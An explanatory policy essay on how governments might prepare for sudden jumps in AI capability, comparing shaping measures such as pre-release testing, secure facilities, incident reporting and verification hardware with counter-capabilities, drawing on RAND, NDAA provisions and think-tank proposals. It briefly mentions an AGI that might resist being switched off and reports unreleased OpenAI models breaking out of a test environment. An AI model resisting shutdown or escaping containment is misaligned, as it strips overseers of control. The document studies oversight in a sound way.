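# How governments should prepare for sudden jumps in AI capability: shaping measures or counter-capabilities

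## What the two kinds of preparation are and what counts as a sudden jump

AI systems may gain abilities of military importance faster than governments can respond. Planners disagree about how to prepare. Some would influence how companies develop, test and guard the technology, some would build defences against a rival who attacks with it, and others rely on restraint and on infrastructure that can withstand an attack. In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). Two months later, he said in a RAND interview that he thought the government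 was not well prepared (*Artificial General Intelligence and National Security*, 2025).

A government in that position could respond in several ways. It could ask to test the model before release and help the company protect it from theft. It could use the million programmers to find and fix security holes in its own networks, assuming that a rival will soon have something similar. Or it could find out which hospitals and power companies would keep running if the fixes came too late. All of these take time to arrange, and the government may have very little time after the announcement.

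### How fast is sudden

A sudden capability jump is a large increase in what AI systems can do that happens quickly compared with the time a government needs to respond. The definition sets no number of months because the same increase can be sudden for one institution and manageable for another. Warning time is the period between the first reliable sign of a capability and its hostile use. Lead time is how long a preparation takes to work after the decision to build it. Officials who wait for the first reliable sign before starting a preparation will be ready only if its lead time is shorter than the warning time.

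Governments can lengthen the warning by testing earlier and better, or they can build what they need in advance so that its lead time doesn't fall during the crisis. Much of the disagreement between the schools is about which of these is more achievable. That depends partly on how fast AI improves, which is an empirical question.

Jumps come in at least three forms, and each gives a different kind of warning. One is a jump in a single field. For example, a model might become far better at breaking into computer networks but remain ordinary at most other things. Mitre calls the extreme case a "wonder weapon", a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that its owner could launch a first cyber strike and completely disable the victim's ability to strike back. Testers who look for this ability in frontier models, the most capable current general models, have a fair chance of seeing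 it coming.

Another form of sudden jump is a rival unexpectedly taking the lead, which can happen even if the best AI in the world has barely improved. In the recorded version of his testimony, Mitre lists this among the contingencies that need a plan, alongside loss of control over an AI system. Testing American models would give little warning of it, because the evidence would be in another country's laboratories and data centres, and intelligence agencies would have to find it there.

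The form that worries people most is runaway progress through automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If each generation shortens the work on the next, governments have less and less time to respond, and one that reacts in time to the first step may be too slow for the second. Mitre's example of a million first-rate programmers could begin as a step in one field and turn into runaway progress, since those programmers could work on AI itself. People disagree about whether progress would feed on itself in this way or stall for lack of computing power or experimental results.

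The testimony builds on a paper of the same title that Mitre and Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND, published in February 2025. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mitre describes as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd did not predict when AGI would arrive, or whether it would, but they set out five problems it would bring. One is the wonder weapon, which could give a state a first-mover advantage, meaning the benefit of having a capability before its rivals. AGI might also shift the balance of power more broadly, for example by changing whether mass beats precision in war or whether hiding beats finding. It might coach people without expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. It might act autonomously enough to count as a player in its own right, possibly one that resists being switched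 off. Finally, the race to build AGI might destabilise relations between states, since a government may act on what it believes a rival has, even if the belief is false.

Not all of the five problems are sudden jumps. The broad shift in power could take years, because it would depend on how well armed forces adopt the technology. Mitre points out that in the history of military innovation, adopting an invention well has tended to matter more than making it first. Addressing one problem can also make another worse. In the RAND interview, Mitre gives the example of a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which makes sense for someone who cares only about keeping the American lead but might push China to race. A moratorium would address the danger of a rogue AI but might let someone else take the lead. He wants a strategy that does not "over-optimize for any one" of the five.

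### Shaping, countering and withstanding

Shaping measures are steps governments take before any conflict or crisis to influence how AI is developed, tested, secured and shared. The standard example is evaluation access, which lets a government test a frontier model, ideally before release and with the safeguards switched off, to see what the model can do, including what the company doesn't let customers do with it. The civilian bodies for such tests are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Another example is a secure environment, an isolated or classified computing facility where officials can test or use a model while protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

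Counter-capabilities are means to defeat, disable, blunt or deter hostile uses of advanced AI. They include automated cyber defence, which finds and repairs weaknesses at machine speed, and the ability to sabotage a rival's AI project. Cyber defence protects the owner's networks, while sabotage involves intruding on someone else's, so an argument for the first does not automatically support the second.

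Resilience is the ability of infrastructure, armed forces and society to keep working during an attack or accident and to recover afterwards. For example, an electricity company is more resilient if it can restore supply by hand when its control network is down, and so is a military unit if it can still fight after losing its satellite links. Resilience helps even when the attacker is unknown or there was no attack.

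The word "shaping" came into this debate from two sources, one of which is American military doctrine. The 2006 edition of Joint Publication 3-0, the US armed forces' manual on joint operations, divided a campaign into six phases: shape, deter, seize the initiative, dominate, stabilise and enable civil authority. In the shape phase, often called phase zero, commanders try to reassure friends and dissuade adversaries through ordinary peacetime activities, such as exercises with allies and arrangements for using bases.

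The other source is assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army and set out in a 1993 report. A planner using it works through five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan rests.
2. Pick out those that could fail within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Devise shaping actions, which try to keep a vulnerable assumption true (or, if it is an unwelcome one, to make it fail).
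5. Devise hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the case where the assumption fails anyway.

Suppose planners assume that the US government will learn of a dangerous AI capability before any rival can use it. A signpost might be the first model to find serious unknown flaws in well-defended software without help. Government access to models before release is a shaping action because it helps keep the assumption true. A hedge is a network defence that works even when the attack itself is the first warning. Counter-capabilities and resilience are both hedges in this sense.

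Military doctrine classifies preparations by when they happen, while RAND's method classifies them by purpose. Under the doctrine, a cyber defence programme built in peacetime would count as part of the shape phase, and so would some deterrence. Purpose is the better guide for AI because nearly everything under discussion would have to start in peacetime, so classifying by time would put almost all of it in the same category.

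Even so, some measures are hard to classify. Export controls on advanced chips shape who can build frontier models, but a government may adopt them mainly to weaken a particular opponent's forces. Verification technology, which checks whether a state or company keeps to agreed limits on AI, is a shaping measure when inspectors use it under a treaty, but an intelligence service that runs the same sensors in secret also gets a list of places to sabotage. A hardened data centre is even harder to classify, because it can provide a secure environment for tests, keep working under attack, and weaken a rival's threat to wreck the project inside.

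These measures can be roughly sorted by how useful they are the day after a rival has used the capability. A testing agreement with an American company will have done most of what it can by then, while a working system for automatic repairs will be more useful than it was the day before. The hardened data centre is useful both before and after, which suggests that some projects do not require a choice between shaping and countering. But a rival who watches a fortified computing site go up cannot tell which purpose its owner had in mind. This is how a security dilemma starts, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other responds in kind.

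### Both kinds in one law

The US Congress has already ordered some preparation of both kinds in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The NDAA is the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through this yearly bill. Three neighbouring sections of the 2026 act are relevant here. The dates in the table come from *The NDAA*, a review of the act by legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026).

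| Section | Body to be set up | Deadline to set it up | Main product due | Body ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Team for AI model assessment and oversight | 1 June 2026 | Assessment framework, 1 June 2027; assessments of major systems, 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2030 |
| 1534 | Task force on AI sandbox environments | 1 April 2026 | Briefing on goals for Congress, 1 August 2026 | 1 January 2030 |
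| 1535 | AI Futures Steering Committee | 1 April 2026 | Report to Congress, 31 January 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

Section 1533 is a shaping measure. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads a team that must write a common framework for judging the performance, testing, documentation and security of the AI models the department uses, and guidelines for models it may buy later. Basumallik and colleagues see two weaknesses. First, the framework is not due until almost a year and a half after enactment, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. By the definition above, even a rise in capability that took twelve months would be sudden for this team. Second, the duty to assess covers only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used purely for research or testing. The department's most powerful system could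 therefore go unassessed if it had only forty users. The section also leaves a gap in relation to Mitre's question, because it deals only with models that the Pentagon uses or is considering. It gives the government no right to examine a model that a company has announced but the Pentagon has not asked to buy.

Section 1534 is also a shaping measure, though a more modest one. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where staff can try out AI tools without touching operational systems, and Congress put as much weight on familiarising ordinary employees as on testing. This is close to what Mitre asked for in his spoken testimony, which was to give operators the technology, with enough computing power and the right networks to experiment. Isolation stops an experiment from damaging the Pentagon's networks, but a fully secure environment would need much more protection to keep a foreign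 intelligence service away from a model's weights. Section 6601 deals with that danger by directing the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The counter-capabilities appear in section 1535. Four months after chairing the hearing where Mitre spoke, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Section 1535, as enacted, has the same deadline for setting up the committee but gives it a vaguer name, and refers to AGI repeatedly without defining it. Kraus found a definition in an earlier version of the act. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the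 committee, whose members include the deputy heads of the armed services.

The committee's duties cover both kinds of preparation. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, gives them in full. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess where adversaries are heading in AI, including any pursuit of AGI. It must also develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against hostile use. Options and strategies are documents, so the three sections order only a plan for counter-capabilities, while for shaping they order a framework and support for working facilities. Other parts of the defence budget, some of them secret, may pay for actual counter-capabilities.

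The plan may lack substance. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or money and required it to meet only once a quarter, so it might meet just three or four times before reporting. Busy senior officials may send subordinates who can draft an acceptable report but leave the hard disagreements for later. But the department has used this type of committee before to force action on software and autonomous weapons.

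By December 2026, the deadlines for setting up all three bodies and the date for the sandbox briefing had passed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the Pentagon complied. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public document showing whether the steering committee existed or had met, and they add that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had asked in a March letter for a briefing within 60 days. The committee's report was still to come, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

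In October the White House separately launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. The defense secretary is a member and one of his under secretaries is a vice chair, so senior Pentagon officials may be contributing to two reports on much the same subject within weeks of each other.

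### What Congress may add

Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act by mid-November 2026, so anything it adds is a proposal. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the war in Iran as the reason for the opposition. The two chambers still had not agreed on a common text when Congress returned after the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

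The drafts lean towards shaping measures. A House subcommittee's text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for putting new models into service quickly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill proposes security standards for AI agents and a statutory review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. It also proposes assessing whether personnel who rely on AI are losing essential fighting skills, which is a resilience measure, though the summary does not use that word. For counter-capabilities, PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, lists a strategy for using AI to find and repair software flaws, due in 180 days, and a senior official for "adversarial AI" by 1 March 2027.

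Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered a much more ambitious amendment in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" that puts both kinds of preparation under one official. The shaping half includes protection for model weights, advice on export controls, and limits on the spread of dangerous systems, possibly modelled on the rules for nuclear secrets. The countering half is a classified research programme against threats that include hostile autonomous weapons and AI-directed cyber operations. A new analytical cell would keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, their key people and their supply chains. It would use this knowledge to judge whether export controls work and to find exploitable weaknesses in rival systems, so the same unit would handle both verification and targeting. The amendment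 would also require war games and written response plans for an acute AI crisis, including how the Pentagon would coordinate with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. Mitre had asked for roughly this kind of plan fifteen months earlier.

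## The case for building shaping capacity first

An AI company can produce a new model in months, while a government may need years to build an office that can judge it. The office has to hire people the companies also want, give them secure computers, and get legal authority to see what the companies have made. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give this difference in speed as the main reason to start early. They argue that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, the best time for a measured response will probably have passed.

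Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build the ability to regulate competently later, if that becomes necessary. Their case rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that its military uses make some government oversight inevitable, and the fourth is that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, which is the most disputed, and address readers who already think it possible.

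Winter and Bullock use "radical" to mean that governments should spend almost without limit on measures that might help, since even a 5 percent chance of improving so large a transition would repay the cost many times over. The same reasoning would equally justify an automated cyber defence programme or a stockpile of spare transformers, so it cannot show that shaping should come first. It also treats money as the main constraint, yet Winter and Bullock describe the US and the EU struggling to hire AI experts, whom companies can pay far more. An expert who tests models for the government is not available to defend its networks.

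A better argument for shaping is that it doesn't require governments to guess correctly which threat will arrive. A team that can test an unreleased model for hacking skill can learn to test for help with pathogens, whereas a vaccine stockpile is useless against a cyberattack. But testers still have to decide what to look for. The classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall below its threshold.

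Some advocates also argue that shaping can be useful even if no jump comes, and they would choose only measures that would be useful either way. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled, but they consider the risk of wasting money acceptable.

### A programme for automated research

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, set out the most detailed programme of that kind in *Preparing for AI research automation* (2026). The paper responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute found good evidence that companies are automating their research quickly, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous the result would be.

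The Institute interprets "pacing" as an if-then rule. Officials and companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI R&D could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving existing AI to more customers or making further automation safe. AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does today. The Institute leaves open the hardest parts of the proposal, which are where to set the thresholds and whether the government should influence how companies use the freed resources.

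It judges near-term policies by five criteria. They should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

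The Institute makes 23 recommendations. The central one is to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, a figure the Institute had earlier paired with a staff of 184. The Institute cares even more about CAISI's position in government than about its budget. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place its own staff inside AI companies, and pay those companies for priority safety and security work.

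Other recommendations try to buy time for slower preparations. The Institute puts the American lead over China at about eight months in model capabilities and about tenfold in computing power. It thinks the US might extend the lead to more than two years, in the best case, by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Even this leading case for shaping doesn't rely on shaping alone, because the programme also includes cyber and biological defences.

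### What happens when a government tests a model

The United States already has voluntary evaluation access. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that created another channel, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Taken together, the two arrangements imply roughly this sequence:

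1. A company gives evaluators its model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do. With them off, it shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a user who finds a way round the refusals.
2. CAISI looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Experts from other agencies can join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, as NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* (2026) describes, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the agreements allow tests in classified environments.
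3. Officials compare the model's cyber abilities with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA then decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
4. If the model is covered and the company has opted in, agencies get access for up to 30 days before any wider release. They also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.
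5. Agencies and partners can use the model to find flaws in important software. A clearinghouse under the Treasury coordinates the checking of those flaws and the distribution of repairs to operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

Outsiders cannot check how closely practice follows this outline. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

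The obvious objection is that knowing about a danger doesn't stop it. Once the 30-day review ends, the company can release the model whatever the testers found. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licences.

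Advocates can reply that the result also informs decisions other than release. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If defenders get such a model a month before attackers do, they can repair some of those flaws in time. This head start helps when software owners install repairs quickly, but it helps less at a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff. The Institute for Progress accepts that proactive patching is much harder in biology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports that thirty days is a third of what an earlier draft of the order proposed.

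More seriously, testing models at release may be too late. AI companies use their newest models internally, and automated AI R&D could be well under way before they prepare a model for sale. Testing under the existing agreements may detect a jump in hacking ability, but it could easily miss the start of runaway progress. The Institute therefore wants CAISI staff inside the companies, and wants the companies to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

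Domestic testing also doesn't directly measure a foreign laboratory's capabilities, but it can help forecast them because foreign laboratories have so far been behind. If Chinese and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail by about eight months, testing the best American model shows what others will soon have. Using tests this way, the Institute estimated that Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model with Mythos's capabilities by the end of 2026, and urged agencies to plan for that date.

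The forecast fails if a rival steals the weights, takes the lead or finds a different route to the same ability. For those cases, the Institute recommends a joint unit of the intelligence agencies that would spy on Chinese laboratories, regulators and chip companies, and warn when their work posed an imminent risk. The objection therefore holds against testing alone but is weaker against the whole programme, though how much warning the unit could provide is uncertain.

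### Standards and thresholds

A test result is more useful if people have agreed beforehand how to respond to it. A standard sets out how to do something, such as how to run a hacking test so that two laboratories get comparable results. A threshold is the result at which someone must act. Companies already set their own thresholds in voluntary safety policies. But CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that a company under competitive pressure may release a model that crosses its own threshold because a rival is likely to release a similar one anyway. Common guidance from CAISI could reduce that pressure, at least among companies that accept it.

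Choosing what to measure is difficult. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, correcting it would have required another bill. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define and update the threshold, and they accept that this takes some power away from elected legislators.

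The June order avoids the problem by measuring what a model can do, but the benchmark is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's published criteria. Secrecy stops companies from tuning a model to score just under the threshold and foreign governments from learning which abilities worry the NSA. It also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, when a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, might have been expected to. The Institute for Progress wants the Department of Commerce, where CAISI sits, to lead on frontier AI, with the NSA supplying expertise on networks.

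The Institute proposes that CAISI work with the companies to write guidelines for very rapid progress in advance. These would cover unacceptable levels of risk, the human oversight required while AI systems do research, how to divide resources between new capabilities and safety, and how to move researchers and computing power without bankrupting a company. Nobody would have to follow the guidelines exactly. The main benefit would be that officials and executives had already planned together how to respond to a jump.

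### Secure environments

Testing and thresholds do little good if someone steals the model. A foreign government that had the weights could run the model, strip out its safeguards and adapt it to its own purposes. CSET considers the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by China. The weights are hard to protect because they sit on the same computers that answer requests from huge numbers of strangers. CSET thinks that even creating the option to secure some models against state attackers could take years, so securing weights is one of the measures governments have the most reason to start early.

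The Institute for Progress proposes that defence and intelligence agencies work with CAISI and research centres such as RAND on common security guidelines, then build a prototype data centre that meets them. The guidelines would aim for SL-4 and SL-5, the top two levels of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. The Institute cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could donate the hardware.

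In an emergency, a company could move the weights of a dangerous model into this facility, where officials could test it with less risk of it escaping. Escape became a practical concern after unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. At a larger scale, agencies could also use the model there to find flaws in critical infrastructure, so part of the spending would go towards defence.

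But the facility protects only the copy inside it. The company still needs copies on its ordinary servers to serve customers and continue research, and a thief would go after those. A government facility is therefore most useful for a model that is not yet in wide use. To protect the rest, companies would have to improve their own security. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring recipients of federal grants and contracts to meet security standards, as the Pentagon already does for its suppliers' cybersecurity.

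### Incident reports

Incident reports supplement capability tests by recording what models did unexpectedly. CSET proposes that a body such as CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office in the Department of Commerce, receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies that can act. If evaluators found a sudden rise in hacking ability, for example, the report might go to the Department of Homeland Security, which could warn the operators of critical infrastructure.

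Existing laws have large gaps. California and New York require frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, but according to the Institute for Progress, neither state's law would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the July breakout. Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closest of all the measures on offer to a warning system for runaway progress, because it would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate AI research.

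The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule proposed under President Biden that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

A company might also hide an incident, so advocates want protection for employees who report one. California's law protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone who tells an appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law.

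Reports do little good if the recipients have never worked together. Egan, Michaels and Withers make this a main concern in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They divide preparation into awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and the ability to contain an incident. To improve containment, they recommend regular exercises with companies, response plans that AI experts help update, and a formal review after each incident.

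### Verification hardware

If the United States slowed its own automated research, its companies would want evidence that Chinese companies were doing the same. Inspectors could get some by visiting data centres in large numbers, but neither side would readily let them see its secrets. The Institute for Progress describes four technologies that might reveal less:

- **Metering.** A device on existing infrastructure records limited signals, such as the power a data centre draws. Training a model and answering customers' questions may produce different patterns, so the inspector can infer the type of work without seeing any data.
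- **Chip mechanisms.** Secure components inside an AI chip help its owner prove specific claims about its use.
- **Spot checks.** An automatic system runs a small sample of past jobs again and compares the results with what the owner declared, while keeping the contents private.
- **AI inspectors.** An AI system that both sides trust examines sensitive records, answers only the agreed question (for instance, whether anyone broke the limit) and then has its memory wiped.

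A small sample can be enough to catch large-scale cheating. Suppose the system reruns a random share *p* of jobs and always detects a false declaration when it reruns one. If a cheater has hidden *k* forbidden jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1 percent sample, that chance is 95 percent for 300 hidden jobs but only 18 percent for 20. Spot checks therefore suit limits on large, sustained activity. They cannot find jobs that ran on undeclared chips, so the Institute also wants intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres with satellites and informants and by tracking chip sales.

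None of the four is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. The Institute proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to decide what states and companies would need to verify and by when. It would fund research teams and arrange access to hardware. Access is a major obstacle because an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The consortium would also coordinate building a complete data centre to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

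The most interesting proposal is a contest between teams from companies or national AI institutes. Each team would receive a small computing cluster and make mock agreements about its use. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. A verification system that survived the contest would deserve more confidence than one tested only by its inventors.

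The Institute warns that without such tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments might be able to verify only crude measures such as shutting data centres. This is a persuasive reason to start research, but it doesn't show that the technology will work in time or that China would allow the devices in. Like other shaping measures, the tools would take a long time to develop, which is a reason to begin now but also makes it doubtful that they would be ready before a jump.

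### Voluntary access and binding powers

The American arrangements depend on companies' goodwill. Egan and colleagues expected that voluntary sharing would probably become insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency. A company has much more to lose from a test that might delay its best product during a race than from a routine test, so cooperation is least certain just after a jump. In case voluntary cooperation fails, they recommend that the White House science office and CAISI prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing.

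The government's goodwill can also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to the company. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement that spring, so voluntary access can survive a bitter dispute. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could abolish it without Congress's approval.

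Britain also relies on companies' consent, since UK AISI has no statutory right to examine an unreleased model. But UK AISI has more money than CAISI, with funding that Winter and Bullock put at roughly ten times as much. Both Conservative and Labour governments have made hiring researchers from frontier companies one of its performance targets. The two institutes have tested models jointly before release and shared results. Joint testing helps Britain learn about systems that mostly come from American companies over which it has little other influence.

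The European Union can compel providers of general-purpose AI models to reduce risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A code of practice explains how providers can meet those duties, including by reporting on how each model fits their safety framework.

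On paper, these powers answer the objection that knowing about a danger does not stop it, but they have limits that matter for military preparation. The Commission has most leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe, and a company could keep a model off that market. It is less clear how far the powers cover a model that an American company uses only internally. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so the Commission enforces product rules and has no mandate to plan for an attack by a hostile state. Finally, the AI Office needs experts to use its powers well, and Winter and Bullock report that the EU struggles to recruit them. Europe has authority that CAISI lacks, but it has fewer experts and less experience than UK AISI.

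Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it did not give the American government comparable powers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

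The outside audit and the board committee are real additions, because until now companies have done much of their own checking. The accord also covers training, which the government's pre-release tests may miss. But it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits of very different rigour. The findings go to the company's board, which has no duty to warn a hospital or a cyber command. Winter and Bullock's general objection to private governance also applies, since a group of companies may write excellent rules but has no legal authority over a member that breaks them. The worry about goodwill therefore largely holds in the United States and Britain. Advocates have a good answer in compulsory reporting and testing, but Winter and Bullock admit that Congress has not taken bills for a federal testing regime seriously.

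### Whether capacity becomes heavy regulation

Some critics fear that governments will use whatever capacity they build. An agency full of AI experts may look for things to regulate, and officials who can examine every model may favour companies they like. The June order already lets agencies help choose who receives a powerful model early. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told *The Register* that such moves could open the way to weaponising the process against companies in conflict with the administration.

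Winter and Bullock take the danger seriously and give two replies. One is that an unprepared government would regulate worse, because it would act quickly and with little information after a frightening incident. The Institute for Progress makes a similar point about proposals to ban new data centres. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that better information makes governments more restrained. An informed government might equally find more reasons to intervene.

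Winter and Bullock's other reply is to choose tools that are hard to abuse. They leave emergency powers out of their programme because these would add much more to a government's power over its citizens than reporting duties, whistleblower protection and skilled testers would. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials sought to punish the company over a contract negotiation by using or threatening measures that might be necessary in a real emergency.

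This answers much of the fear about heavy regulation, but it weakens the answer to the earlier objection about stopping. The safest tools only provide information. A government that limits itself to them may see a dangerous model coming and have no lawful way to delay it. If it adds a power to delay releases, it must trust future officials not to misuse that power. Conditional powers are the most promising compromise. Congress could pass a law that takes effect only when a model crosses a defined threshold, with time limits and oversight by elected officials. Winter and Bullock support such if-then rules, and the Institute's version of pacing depends on them, but so far nobody has agreed on the thresholds.

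## The case for building counter-capabilities first

Supporters of counter-capabilities point out that American law does not reach laboratories in China. American officials cannot delay a dangerous model there, send CAISI's testers to examine it, or make a Chinese company report what its internal models have done. If a rival's AI jumps ahead, the United States may find out late, perhaps only when an attack begins. Its safety will then depend on whether it can survive and defeat whatever the rival has produced, even if every American model has been tested and its weights secured.

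People who accept this premise disagree about which capabilities to build. Some want American forces and AI companies to be able to absorb an attack and respond. Others want to repair domestic software and find ways into an opponent's before the opponent does the same. Others want to get new AI to the troops as fast as possible. The most aggressive proposal is to threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

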